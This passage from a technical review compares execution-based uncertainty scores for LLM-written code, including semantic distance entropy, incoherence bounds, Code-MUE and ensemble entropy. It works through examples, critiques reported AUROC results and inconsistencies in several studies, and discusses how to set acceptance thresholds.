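Here $\delta_k$ is the cost of the difference between a program from cluster $i$ and one from cluster $j$ on input $k$. It depends on whether the programs crash:

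| Results of the two programs on one input | Cost |
|---|---|
| The same output | 0 |
| Different outputs | 1 |
| An output and an error | 1 |
| Errors of different types | 0.8 |
| Errors of the same type | 0.6 |

Two programs that fail in the same way may have related faults, but they are not necessarily equivalent. He et al. chose the costs by judgement. Fitting them separately for each model changed the AUROC by at most about 0.01.

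The last penalty can put programs that behave almost identically far apart. Programs that raise the same error on all ten inputs form one cluster, so their errors add no distance. If one of them instead returns a value on a single input, it moves to its own cluster, 0.64 from the rest, because the nine shared errors now count 0.6 each and the one difference counts 1, averaged over ten inputs. By comparison, two programs that never crash and differ on one input in ten are only 0.1 apart.

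He and colleagues combine the distances into two scores, Semantic Distance Entropy (SDE) and Dominant Semantic Distance Entropy (DSDE):

$$\text{SDE} = \sum_{i<j} p_i\, p_j\, d_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{DSDE} = \sum_{i \neq c^*} p_i\, d_{c^*,i}$$

In both SDE and DSDE, $p_i$ is cluster $i$'s share of the samples. SDE compares every pair of clusters, while DSDE compares the other clusters with $c^*$, the cluster that contains the program the user will see.

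We can compute both for the ten programs that were meant to return the second-largest value in a list. Six were program A, which counts ties separately, three were program B, which removes duplicates first, and one was program C, which returns the second-smallest value. On the four test inputs, A and B differ twice, A and C once, and B and C three times. No two clusters share an error, so the distances are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.75, and

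$$\text{SDE} = 0.6 \times 0.3 \times 0.50 + 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.25 + 0.3 \times 0.1 \times 0.75 = 0.1275$$

DSDE depends on which program the user sees:

| Program shown | Calculation | DSDE |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.25 | 0.175 |
| B | 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.75 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75 | 0.375 |

The entropy of 0.90 and the SDE of 0.1275 measure the model's uncertainty about the task, so they are the same whichever program the user sees. DSDE scores an individual program, and it is more than twice as high for C as for A because C is further from what the model usually writes. If the model's first program is C, the high DSDE is a reason to distrust that program, but the model may still be able to do the task. DSDE measures only distance from the other samples, so B gets the same score as C even though B is a defensible reading of the prompt and C is wrong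 under any reading.

The distances also depend on how common each kind of input is. Two of the four test inputs contain ties for the largest value, but only about 0.25% of random lists of five numbers from 1 to 1,000 do. On these random lists, the distance between A and B would fall from 0.50 to about 0.0025, and their disagreement would add almost nothing to SDE. It would still account for most of the plain entropy if at least one list had a tie. Which measure is better depends on the purpose. Someone who will run the program on random lists can ignore the difference, but a program that mishandles ties will fail a test suite that includes a tie.

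### Incoherence and a lower bound on error

Incoherence, the measure in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, also compares pairs of programs, and it comes with a guarantee. Valentin and colleagues define it as the probability that two independently sampled programs, $f_1$ and $f_2$, give different results on an input $X$ drawn at random from a realistic distribution. The error is the probability that one sampled program $f$ differs from the correct function $f^*$ on such an input:

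$$I = P(f_1(X) \neq f_2(X)) \qquad\qquad E = P(f(X) \neq f^*(X))$$

If two programs disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong. The probability of disagreement is therefore at most the probability that the first is wrong plus the probability that the second is wrong:

$$I \leq 2E$$

The error is thus at least half the incoherence, which we can estimate without knowing the correct function. Valentin and colleagues estimate it by repeatedly picking two of ten sampled programs and running both on a generated input.

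For the second-largest task, picking pairs from the ten programs and inputs from the list of four gives an incoherence of 0.255, exactly twice the SDE. Incoherence is twice the SDE whenever no two clusters crash on the same input, so SDE is then itself a lower bound on the error of the sampled programs. Incoherence compares two programs on one input at a time, so a pair that differs on one input in ten counts a tenth as much as a pair that differs on all ten, although He and colleagues classify it as a binary measure, under which two programs either agree or disagree.

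The bound here is 0.1275. The actual error is 0.175 if A is the correct program and 0.375 if B or C is. These match the three values of DSDE. Without shared crashes, DSDE is the error the samples would have if the program shown were correct.

A different argument gives a tighter bound. On each input, the share of programs that are right can't exceed the share that return the most common result. So at least 0%, 10%, 30% and 30% of the ten programs are wrong on the four inputs, for an average error of at least 0.175. This bound is never weaker than half the incoherence, because if the most common result has a share $m$, two random picks disagree with a probability of at most $1 - m^2$, which is at most $2(1-m)$.

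Picking two programs at random from ten, with replacement, pairs a program with itself a tenth of the time. A deterministic program never disagrees with itself, so these pairs make the estimated incoherence 10% too low on average. Comparing only different programs would raise the estimate in the example from 0.255 to 0.283.

The bound holds only if the task has a single correct behaviour. If both treatments of ties are acceptable, the only mistake among the ten programs is C's answer to [4, 7, 9, 2]. The error is then 0.025, below the lower bound of 0.1275.

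Another version, for whole programs, uses the probability that two programs differ on at least one input. For clusters of six, three and one, that probability is 0.54, so at least 27% of the programs must be wrong on some input. If A is correct, 40% are wrong. This version bounds the quantity that pass@1 measures, but like plain entropy, it doesn't account for how many inputs the programs disagree on.

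Valentin and colleagues show that if 299 independent pairs of programs, each run on its own random input, all agree, then the incoherence is at most 1% with 95% confidence. This would require 598 programs, so in practice they reuse the same ten, and the guarantee then applies to those ten programs rather than to the model that wrote them.

### The entropy of a similarity graph

Averages over pairs, such as incoherence, can hide how the agreement is arranged. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Code-MUE*, use a score that depends on the arrangement as well. For each pair among $N$ programs, they calculate $W_{ij}$, the share of test inputs on which the two programs behave the same. They treat the programs as points in a graph, with $W_{ij}$ as the strength of the link between two of them. Dividing the table of these values by $N$ gives a matrix whose eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ sum to one, and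 the score is

$$U = -\frac{1}{\ln N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \lambda_k \ln \lambda_k$$

The sum is the von Neumann entropy, which Kernel Language Entropy also uses for short answers. Here the similarities come from running the programs instead of from an NLI model, and there is no spreading time to choose. Dividing the entropy by $\ln N$ gives a score between 0, when all the programs behave identically, and 1, when no two agree on any input.

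For the second-largest task, the non-zero eigenvalues are 0.761, 0.203 and 0.036. Their entropy is 0.65, and dividing by ln 10 gives a score of 0.28. The table compares this task with two invented cases. The average in the table includes each program's agreement with itself, and discrete semantic entropy is divided by ln 10 to put it on the same scale as the score.

| Ten programs | Average agreement | Discrete semantic entropy | Code-MUE score |
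|---|---|---|---|
| Second-largest task | 0.745 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Two clusters of five that differ on every input | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Ten different programs, each pair agreeing on four inputs in nine | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The last two rows have the same average agreement and therefore the same incoherence. But with two clusters of five, up to half the programs could be correct on every input, while with ten different programs, at most one could be. Discrete semantic entropy separates the two cases, but it gives the ten different programs the maximum score even though they agree on almost half the inputs. The Code-MUE score falls in between because it counts partial agreement.

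Like the other scores, this one depends on how failures are treated. Ren and colleagues count two errors of the same type as agreement. A program with a syntax error agrees with nothing, and two programs that both exceed the time limit on an input count as disagreeing on it, because they may have been slow for different reasons.

The rule for time limits can produce a high score even when the programs do not disagree. One HumanEval problem is to count the $n$-digit numbers that start or end with 1. The programs that Ren and colleagues examined counted them one by one, which is correct but takes too long when $n$ is large. If ten identical programs run out of time on half the inputs, the score is 0.73. Ren and colleagues defend this as a safety feature, since a program that does not finish is unreliable anyway. But half of their test inputs are meant to be boundary cases, including the largest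 standard integer, about $9 \times 10^{18}$. Such inputs could penalise a simple loop that is fast enough for every number a user would enter.

### Pooling samples from several models

Another HumanEval problem in the same study is to find the even digits between two integers. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B consistently wrote programs that return even integers instead, including 10 and 12, which are not digits. None of the programs was correct, but the Code-MUE score was 0.0485, close to its minimum. Measuring disagreement within one model cannot reveal an error that the model makes consistently. Ren and colleagues suspect that programs for finding even integers were much more common in the training data.

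Ensemble semantic entropy, from *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, adds samples from other models, which may make different mistakes. For $L$ models, it averages their probabilities for each cluster $s$ and takes the entropy of the averages:

$$\bar p(s \mid x) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} p_\ell(s \mid x) \qquad\qquad H_{\text{ESE}} = -\sum_s \bar p(s \mid x) \ln \bar p(s \mid x)$$

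A discrete version uses each model's cluster shares, so it needs no token probabilities. In both versions, the result has two parts:

$$H_{\text{ESE}} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} H_\ell + \text{JSD}$$

The first part is the average of the models' own semantic entropies. The second, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if all the models have the same distribution over clusters and at most $\ln L$ if they have no cluster in common.

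In the paper's example, a program must read a list backwards and count the steps needed to collect the numbers from 1 to $k$. Three programs by Qwen3-8B contain the same mistake, so their semantic entropy is zero. Programs by GLM4-9B make a different mistake. If each model's programs form a single cluster and the two clusters differ, each model has an entropy of zero, but the ensemble has an entropy of 0.69, all of it from the second part.

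The ensemble can also be less uncertain than one of its members. Suppose a second model attempts the second-largest task and writes program B nine times and program A once. Averaging its shares with those of the first model gives 0.35 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.05 for C. The entropy is 0.82, compared with 0.90 for the first model alone. Of the 0.82, 0.61 is the average uncertainty within the models and 0.21 is the disagreement between them.

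The paper tests how often two models make the same mistake by taking three programs from GLM4-9B and three from Qwen3-8B for each easy LiveCodeBench problem. Among problems with at least three wrong programs, the largest cluster contained five or six wrong programs in 6% of cases, compared with 31% and 49% when all six programs came from a single model. Part of this drop occurs because one model sometimes solves a problem that the other fails, which leaves three wrong programs, too few to form a cluster of five. The 6% therefore doesn't establish that the models rarely make the same mistake when both are wrong.

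On such problems, adding a weaker model can also raise the entropy when the strong model is consistently right. If the strong model writes ten correct programs and the weak one writes ten wrong programs that all behave differently, the ensemble's entropy is 1.84, while the strong model's programs alone have an entropy of zero. Weighting the models equally makes sense when they are about equally capable.

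### Repeated prompting

A single model can also be tested by showing it one of its own programs. In 2024, Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed adding a model's earlier response to the prompt and asking the question again. If the model knows which answers are acceptable, the earlier response should have little influence on the next one. A strong influence suggests that it lacks the knowledge to choose. Mutual information measures this influence:

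$$\text{MI} = \sum_{i,t} \mu(i,t) \ln \frac{\mu(i,t)}{\mu(i)\,\mu(t)}$$

Here $\mu(i,t)$ is the probability that the first program falls in cluster $i$ and the second in cluster $t$, while $\mu(i)$ and $\mu(t)$ are the separate probabilities of each. Suppose a model writes program A for the second-largest task 60% of the time and program B 40%, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.67. If the proportions stay the same whichever program the model is shown first, the mutual information is zero, and the variation probably reflects the ambiguous prompt. If the model always copies the behaviour of the program it is shown, the mutual information is also 0.67.

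Sharma and David adapted the method to code by clustering the programs with symbolic execution. They estimate the probabilities from length-normalised likelihoods, which brings back the problem of weighting long programs. Their worked example, which uses the three codegen-6B-mono programs, mistakenly gives a mutual information of 2.18, when the value for three clusters cannot exceed ln 3, or 1.10. The nine joint probabilities add up to 1.09 instead of 1, and they do not match the weights of the individual programs.

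## How well the scores predict whether code is correct

Studies of uncertainty scores for programs report either an AUROC or the Pearson correlation, $r$, between the score and correctness. The correlation is −1 if correctness falls in a straight line as uncertainty rises, and 0 if they have no linear relation. Its square, $r^2$, is the share of the variation in correctness that a straight line accounts for, so the line accounts for a quarter of the variation when $r$ is −0.5.

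### Entropy from symbolic clusters

Sharma and David ran one of the first such tests, on the 831 problems that LiveCodeBench then contained: 239 easy, 332 medium and 260 hard. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct attempted all of them, and codegen-6B-mono only the easy ones. They drew five programs per problem with Kuhn and colleagues' sampling settings, clustered them by symbolic execution, and compared each score with the share of tests that the top-ranked program passed. The correlations on the easy problems were:

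| Score | GPT-3.5 | codegen-6B-mono |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic clusters, length-normalised weights | −0.56 | −0.24 |
| Symbolic clusters, equal weights | −0.51 | −0.31 |
| Mutual information over symbolic clusters | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Kuhn and colleagues' version for text | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| Probability of the top-ranked program | 0.17 | 0.02 |

The last row measures confidence instead of uncertainty, so a useful score would have a positive correlation. For GPT-3.5, the entropy's correlation stayed at about −0.5 on medium and hard problems. Sharma and David call the relation "strong" in their abstract and "weak" in their introduction. With a correlation of −0.56, the score accounts for only 31% of the variation in tests passed, which is still useful.

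Two of the paper's significance tests are inconsistent. For codegen-6B-mono, the text version of mutual information has a correlation of −0.19 with a p-value of 0.27, while the symbolic version has a correlation of −0.17 with a p-value of 0.03. If both tests used the same number of problems, the stronger correlation would have the lower p-value, so they probably used different numbers. This matters little for the main contrast, between correlations of about −0.5 and −0.04.

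Symbolic clusters may not work as well for newer models. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* gave CrossHair 30 seconds per pair, three times Sharma and David's limit, and still found a much weaker correlation with symbolic clusters than with clusters based on outputs. The paper attributes this to frequent timeouts on complex programs and to counterexamples that use invalid inputs, such as a negative array length.

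### Functional entropy and cheaper scores

Bouchard and colleagues ran a larger test on 1,711 problems: 1,055 Python problems from LiveCodeBench, 386 basic Java exercises from MultiPL-E and 270 database questions from LiveSQLBench. Five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three versions of Gemini 2.5) each wrote eleven programs per problem, and the test measured how well the scores predicted whether the first program was correct. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models.

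| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional entropy | 0.83–0.86 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.67–0.84 |
| Share of samples equivalent to the first program | 0.83–0.87 | 0.62–0.69 | 0.66–0.78 |
| CodeBLEU similarity | 0.74–0.81 | 0.66–0.69 | – |
| Certainty at the least certain token | 0.77–0.80 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.62–0.71 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.58–0.76 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.53–0.68 |
| P(True) | 0.75–0.83 | 0.53–0.69 | 0.65–0.82 |
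| Confidence stated in words | 0.60–0.80 | 0.55–0.62 | 0.54–0.74 |

The score in the fourth row comes from the entropy of the model's most likely next tokens at the step where the model was least certain. For P(True), the model sees its first program but not the other samples. For the last row, the model chooses one of six phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

A score that uses the judge's equivalence decisions had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language. P(True) was highest in two, both on SQL, where it reached 0.82 for GPT-4o compared with 0.78 for functional entropy. CodeBLEU and the probability of the least likely token were each highest in one Java combination.

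The certainty at the least certain token is the best of the scores that take little compute, since it needs only one program and no judge. Averaged over the five models, functional entropy beats its AUROC by 0.075 on Python, 0.079 on SQL and 0.023 on Java. A single AUROC on the Java or SQL problems has a standard error of about 0.03, so the Java difference could easily be chance for any one model. Whether a lead of about 0.08 justifies ten extra programs and at least ten calls to a judge depends on how much harm a missed bug would do.

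Functional entropy still had an AUROC of 0.83 on Python programs written by Gemini-2.5-Pro, a reasoning model. The length-normalised probability of the program had an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.76 for GPT-4o-mini. Perhaps the model's reasoning determines the solution before it writes the program, so the program's tokens have high probability whether the solution is right or wrong.

Using token probabilities to weight the clusters lowered functional entropy's average AUROC from 0.85 to 0.81 on Python and from 0.76 to 0.72 on SQL, and left it unchanged on Java. In most cases, the AUROC with five extra programs was within 0.01 to 0.02 of the AUROC with ten.

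Bouchard and colleagues suggest that the Java results are lower because Java programs contain more boilerplate, which leaves less room for samples to differ. The choice of problems seems a better explanation. The five models' pass@1 ranges from 0.51 to 0.91 on Python but only from 0.48 to 0.57 on Java, although the Java exercises are basic. When strong and weak models fail about equally often on easy exercises, many of the failures probably have a common cause, such as a vague task description or a mismatch with the tests. A model would then fail in the same way in every sample.

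He and colleagues compare languages more cleanly, because their HumanEval-X experiment uses the same 164 problems in each. For GPT-4o-mini, the AUROC of DSDE was 0.757 on Python, 0.745 on Java and 0.804 on C++. With the same model, DSDE had an AUROC of 0.752 on MBPP and 0.844 on LiveCodeBench, both in Python. The AUROC therefore varied more between benchmarks than between languages.

### Scores from running the programs

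In their main experiment, He and colleagues sampled ten programs at temperature 0.6 for each of the 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, with ten test inputs. They predicted whether the first program passes every test. The table compares their distance-based scores, SDE and DSDE, with three baselines: incoherence, HonestCoder's similarity score, and semantic entropy over clusters formed by a language model.

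| Model | Pass@1 | SDE | DSDE | Incoherence | HonestCoder | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.31 | 0.827 | 0.844 | 0.669 | 0.646 | 0.605 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.826 | 0.844 | 0.534 | 0.646 | 0.607 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.61 | 0.794 | 0.808 | 0.688 | 0.668 | 0.639 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.83 | 0.818 | 0.825 | 0.606 | 0.739 | 0.687 |

On these figures, distance-based scores work about as well for a strong model as for weak ones. DSDE is slightly ahead of SDE throughout the table, but for DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an open model, SDE had the higher AUROC (0.778, against 0.769 for DSDE). DSDE predicts less well when the first program is not typical of what the model writes.

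DSDE predicted correctness better at higher temperatures. For GPT-4o-mini, its result rose from 0.779 at a temperature of 0.2 to 0.844 at 0.6 and 0.853 at 0.8. With only three programs and three inputs, it still reached 0.783 and took about two seconds per problem on average.

Two LiveCodeBench problems illustrate why distance might matter. GPT-4o-mini's ten programs for each problem split into clusters of eight and two, so the entropy is 0.50 for both. In the digit-replacement exercise, the clusters differ on one input in ten because two programs crash on a negative number. The other problem asks how much water is left in a glass and a mug after a series of pourings. Its clusters differ on every input, and both are wrong. DSDE is 0.02 for the digit problem and 0.80 for the water problem. The second score is higher partly because the first program for the water problem belongs to the smaller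 cluster.

The distances seem to add little overall, so examples like these may be rare. An appendix on time limits has a column headed "SE", which the paper does not define, with an AUROC of 0.824 for GPT-4o-mini. "SE" is almost certainly plain entropy over the execution clusters, since the figure changes with the time limit for running programs. If so, SDE improves on plain entropy by only 0.002 and DSDE by 0.020. The distances help more in predicting the share of tests passed, where the correlation is −0.54 for "SE", −0.59 for SDE and −0.62 for DSDE. This makes sense, since a program that differs from the others on few inputs is likely to fail few tests.

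### Two conflicting results for the same measure

Semantic entropy with a language model as the judge has an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.69 in He and colleagues' table, while Bouchard and colleagues report 0.83 to 0.86 for functional entropy. Both studies use LiveCodeBench and have two models in common.

| | Bouchard and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Programs per problem | 11 | 10 |
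| Temperature | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Program to predict | Written from the most likely tokens | First sample |
| Judge | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Unnamed language model |
| Judge's prompt | Published | Not published |
| Pass@1, GPT-4o-mini | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| AUROC, GPT-4o-mini | 0.859 | 0.607 |
| AUROC, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.857 | 0.639 |

The problems and models cannot explain a gap of 0.22 to 0.25, and one extra program is unlikely to matter. He et al. found that using between 5 and 20 programs instead of 10 changed DSDE's AUROC by at most 0.024, though they tested this on only 50 problems.

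Temperature probably explains only a little of the gap. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 increased the AUROC of SDE by 0.011 and of DSDE by 0.009. Even raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 increased them by only 0.057 and 0.074. A judge that reads the programs could be more sensitive to temperature, but it would have to be several times more sensitive than these scores to explain the gap.

The remaining possible explanation is the judge and its prompt. A weaker judge alone would not explain the gap, because Bouchard and colleagues still got 0.836 on GPT-4o-mini's Python programs with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their prompt asks whether two programs would produce the same outputs. He and colleagues attribute their baseline to Farquhar and colleagues, whose prompt for short answers asks whether one answer semantically entails another. If they used similar wording for programs, the judge may have accepted almost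 any two attempts at the same task as equivalent. NLI models make this mistake, and their clusters give an AUROC close to 0.5 on Python. The baseline's values of 0.61 to 0.69 would fit a judge that makes it less often, but He and colleagues don't report cluster counts that could confirm this.

The execution results support this explanation. If the "SE" column is entropy over execution clusters, then plain entropy reached 0.824 on the same programs for which the language model's clusters gave 0.607, so the entropy formula did not cause the lower score. Together, the two papers show that entropy can predict errors well with either kind of judge, provided the judge separates programs that behave differently. They don't show that semantic distance is much better than entropy. They also don't show which judge is better, which would require running both on the same programs.

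### Doubts about the baseline figures

The result for incoherence in He and colleagues' table is also hard to explain. Incoherence is exactly twice SDE unless programs from different clusters crash on the same input, and only about a fifth of the runs crashed. The two scores should therefore rank problems in a similar order, yet for GPT-4o-mini the AUROC is 0.826 for SDE and 0.534 for incoherence. The incoherence baseline used 1,000 inputs instead of ten, but that probably doesn't explain the gap, because DSDE barely changed between those numbers. Valentin and colleagues define incoherence for random pairs of programs, whereas He and colleagues describe it as comparing the dominant behaviour with the alternatives, so they may have tested a different calculation.

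Moreover, the rows for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini are almost the same. The HonestCoder figures match to three decimal places, not only for AUROC but also for both correlations with the share of tests passed. The AUROC of the entropy baseline differs by 0.002. These matches could conceivably result from copying the baselines from one row to the other, but the distance scores match as well:

| AUROC | All | Easy | Medium | Hard |
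|---|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCoder, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.646 | 0.645 | 0.576 | 0.570 |
| HonestCoder, GPT-4o-mini | 0.646 | 0.645 | 0.576 | 0.570 |
| DSDE, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.844 | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.831 |
| DSDE, GPT-4o-mini | 0.844 | 0.796 | 0.752 | 0.829 |

The standard error of an AUROC on 1,055 problems is about 0.012, so two models would rarely agree this closely even if the scores worked equally well for both. The test inputs also covered 93.7% of the lines of code for each model. But the paper reports very different pass@1 rates for the two models, 31% and 49%. Most likely, both rows come largely from one set of programs, and the paper doesn't show which model wrote them. Until this is clarified, it is safer to count the two rows as one result. The results for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Claude Opus 4.5 don't have this problem.

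### What can make a score look better than it is

Mixing easy and hard problems raises the AUROC of any score that reflects difficulty. Suppose half the problems are easy and a model solves 90% of them, while it solves 30% of the hard ones. A score that knew only whether a problem was easy or hard would have an AUROC of 0.81, although it could not distinguish a right program from a wrong one at the same level. The AUROC of DSDE within each level of LiveCodeBench indicates how much this matters:

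| Model | All | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.808 | 0.730 | 0.762 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.825 | 0.482 | 0.733 | 0.839 |

For Gemini, the figure for every difficulty level is below the overall figure, by 0.065 on average. Claude's result on easy problems is close to chance, but it is imprecise because Claude solved 95% of them. If about a third of the problems are easy, only around 16 programs were wrong, and the standard error is about 0.07. The overall figure suits a user whose tasks vary in difficulty as much as LiveCodeBench's, but it is too high for a user whose tasks are all similarly difficult. Bouchard and colleagues report only results for all difficulty levels combined, so part of functional entropy's 0.83 to 0.86 probably also reflects differences in difficulty between problems.

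Sharma and David avoided this problem by computing their correlations within each difficulty level, which also makes their entropy look more competitive with the newer scores. For GPT-3.5, they found correlations of −0.56 on easy problems and about −0.5 on the others. He and colleagues reported DSDE correlations of −0.65 on easy problems, −0.47 on medium and −0.52 on hard for the model they label GPT-3.5-Turbo.

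Seeding the fuzzer with a benchmark's tests also inflates the results. The test writers chose inputs that expose likely mistakes, and the benchmark uses the same tests to judge whether programs are correct. A user with a new task would not have these tests. When He and colleagues generated inputs from the argument types alone, the AUROC on LiveCodeBench fell from 0.844 to 0.787 for DSDE and from 0.826 to 0.786 for SDE. These lower figures are better estimates for tasks without tests, and they show almost no lead for DSDE over SDE.

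The 0.2-second time limit gave the best results on these same problems, so using it may also overstate the method's performance, but by at most about 0.025.

Weak tests can make an uncertainty score look too bad or too good. If a faulty program passes the tests and is labelled correct, a score that rightly flags it will look worse than it is. But if the score is computed from inputs similar to those in the tests, it can miss the same fault. The program then counts as a correct answer with low uncertainty, which raises the AUROC. In the exercise that asks for the second-largest value, tests without ties would accept programs that treat ties differently, and inputs derived from those tests would probably put these programs in one cluster. The same can happen with SQL, where Bouchard and colleagues accept a query if its result matches that of the reference query.

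LiveCodeBench uses recent contest problems so that models are unlikely to have seen them in training, but each new model is more likely to have seen them. A model that has memorised a correct solution will repeat it in every sample, so any score based on agreement will easily predict that the code is correct. None of the studies separates problems published before a model's training from those published after it.

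### Programs that are all wrong in the same way

Any score based on disagreement, including SDE, DSDE, incoherence and the Code-MUE score, has a maximum AUROC of $1 - r + rz/2$. Here $r$ and $z$ are the shares of wrong and correct programs, respectively, whose samples all agree.

Valentin and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o gives a rough lower bound for $r$. They tested ten programs per task on 10,000 inputs. Of the tasks on which at least one program made a mistake, 26% in MBPP and 28% in HumanEval showed no disagreement among the programs. All ten programs made the same mistakes on those tasks, so a user would have seen a wrong program whichever one was shown. On the other tasks, the program shown may have been right, so $r$ is at least 0.26 for MBPP and 0.28 for HumanEval.

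Even if every correct program came with perfect agreement among the samples, the AUROC could not exceed 0.87 on MBPP and 0.86 on HumanEval. If a fifth of the correct programs came with some disagreement, the limits would be 0.84 and 0.83. This may partly explain why DSDE reached only about 0.75 on both benchmarks, although that result is for GPT-4o-mini. With 50 sampled programs instead of ten, the limit rises to about 0.91, because some of the extra programs may behave differently from the majority.

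The same formula can be used in reverse, to calculate from a measured AUROC the largest possible share of wrong programs with an entropy of zero. Bouchard and colleagues' functional entropy reached an AUROC of 0.859 on GPT-4o-mini's Python programs, so that share is at most 28%. Shared errors are therefore a minority of the errors on these problems, but they could account for most of the gap between the measured AUROC and a perfect one.

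Token probabilities and P(True) don't depend on disagreement, so they could in principle catch some shared errors. Bouchard and colleagues tried three scores that combine token probabilities with several samples, including one that multiplies a program's length-normalised probability by its similarity to the others. None had the highest AUROC for any combination of model and language. The researchers did not try combining P(True) with functional entropy. That might be more promising, because P(True) was the best score for GPT-4o on SQL.

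### Adding a second model

*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* tested ensemble semantic entropy on LiveCodeBench with seven models from the GLM, Qwen3 and gpt-oss families. It used twelve programs per problem, from one model or split evenly between two, and clustered them by their outputs. It measured correctness as the average share of hidden tests that the twelve programs passed.

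For single models, the correlation between discrete semantic entropy and correctness ranged from −0.60 to −0.74. Weighting clusters by likelihood made almost no difference. Entropy over strings was unreliable, with correlations from −0.43 for gpt-oss-120B to +0.27 for Qwen3-14B, for which higher uncertainty went with better programs. The semantic entropy correlations are stronger than Sharma and David's partly because the target is an average over twelve programs, so it doesn't depend on which program comes first. The correlations also mix problems of different difficulty.

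| First model | Second model | First alone | Second alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B | −0.674 | −0.737 | −0.740 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | −0.686 | −0.674 | −0.704 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | −0.596 | −0.668 | −0.712 |

GLM4-9B alone was as good as its ensemble with Qwen3-8B. The gain from combining them looks large because the paper compares each ensemble with its first model, in this case Qwen3-8B. The pair of gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-Coder-30B is better evidence, because it clearly beats both of its members. The comparison still isn't exact, because the ensemble's score is compared with the average correctness of both models' programs, while each model's score is compared with the correctness of its own programs. The results suggest that adding a second model helps, especially one from another family, but the improvement in correlation is modest.

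### Entropy probes on small code models

Semantic entropy probes, which predict entropy from a model's hidden state, would avoid sampling and clustering. Rakasi and colleagues tested them on three small models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B) using HumanEval and BigCodeBench. They trained the probes on entropy from symbolic clusters, weighted by length-normalised token probabilities. One probe uses the hidden state just before the program begins, and another uses the hidden state near the end.

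The probes' correlations with passing the tests ranged from −0.196 to −0.475. Average entropy per token, which needs no training, had correlations of −0.416, −0.234 and −0.216 for the three models, so the probes were not clearly better. Rakasi and colleagues call all these correlations weak, but a correlation with a yes-or-no outcome tends to look low. If half the programs pass and the scores of right and wrong programs follow two bell curves of equal width, correlations of −0.196 and −0.475 correspond to AUROCs of about 0.61 and 0.78.

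The sample may also be very small. The paper's accuracy figures for HumanEval differ by multiples of 3.23 percentage points, which is one problem in 31. If the correlations come from the same 31 problems, a correlation of −0.30 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.59 to 0.06. Such results cannot show whether probes work on code.

Rakasi and colleagues compute the score they call P(True) as the share of sampled programs that pass the tests, so it uses the same tests whose results it is supposed to predict. It appears far better than the other scores in the study, with correlations of 0.84, 0.78 and 0.30, but these show only that a model which often solves a problem will probably solve it again. The score is also unavailable when there are no tests.

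### Newer models and larger tasks

The newest model in these studies is Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, which appears only in He and colleagues' experiments. Its AUROC of 0.825 is encouraging, but a more accurate model would make fewer mistakes on LiveCodeBench, and the remaining ones may be mistakes it makes consistently, which semantic entropy doesn't detect. Measuring the AUROC for such a model would require harder problems, because a handful of failures gives a very imprecise estimate.

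There is also no direct evidence about changes that span several files. He and colleagues describe BigCodeBench as "repository-scale", but each of its tasks is to write a single function that uses existing software libraries. Even on these single-function tasks, DSDE's AUROC for GPT-4o-mini was only 0.668, compared with 0.844 on LiveCodeBench. Clustering by predicates instead of outputs may account for part of the drop.

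Agents that write, run and revise code over many steps differ even more from what these experiments tested. Bouchard and colleagues limit their claims to a single prompt and response, and warn that errors may carry over from one step to the next. An agent may also change different files and run different commands in two runs, so comparing the outputs of one function would cover only part of what it did.

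## Setting a threshold and acting on the score

A system can act on an uncertainty score by accepting a program only if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, it can send the program to a reviewer or a stronger model, or ask the user a question instead of answering. The share of problems answered and the error rate among those answers show how well the threshold works. AUROC measures neither, so choosing a threshold requires testing on problems with known outcomes.

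### Choosing a threshold

Here is an invented example. A model writes programs for 100 problems, and tests show that 60 are right. We compute the semantic entropy of ten samples for each problem and count the right and wrong programs in each band:

| Entropy | Right | Wrong | Error rate in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 6 | 15% |
| 0.33 to 0.50 | 15 | 6 | 29% |
| 0.51 to 1.00 | 7 | 10 | 59% |
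| Above 1.00 | 3 | 18 | 86% |

Adding up the bands gives the result of each possible threshold:

| Highest entropy accepted | Problems answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 6 | 15% |
| 0.50 | 62 | 12 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 79 | 22 | 28% |
| No limit | 100 | 40 | 40% |

A stricter threshold leaves fewer answers and fewer mistakes among them. No threshold gets the error rate below 15%, because six wrong programs have zero entropy.

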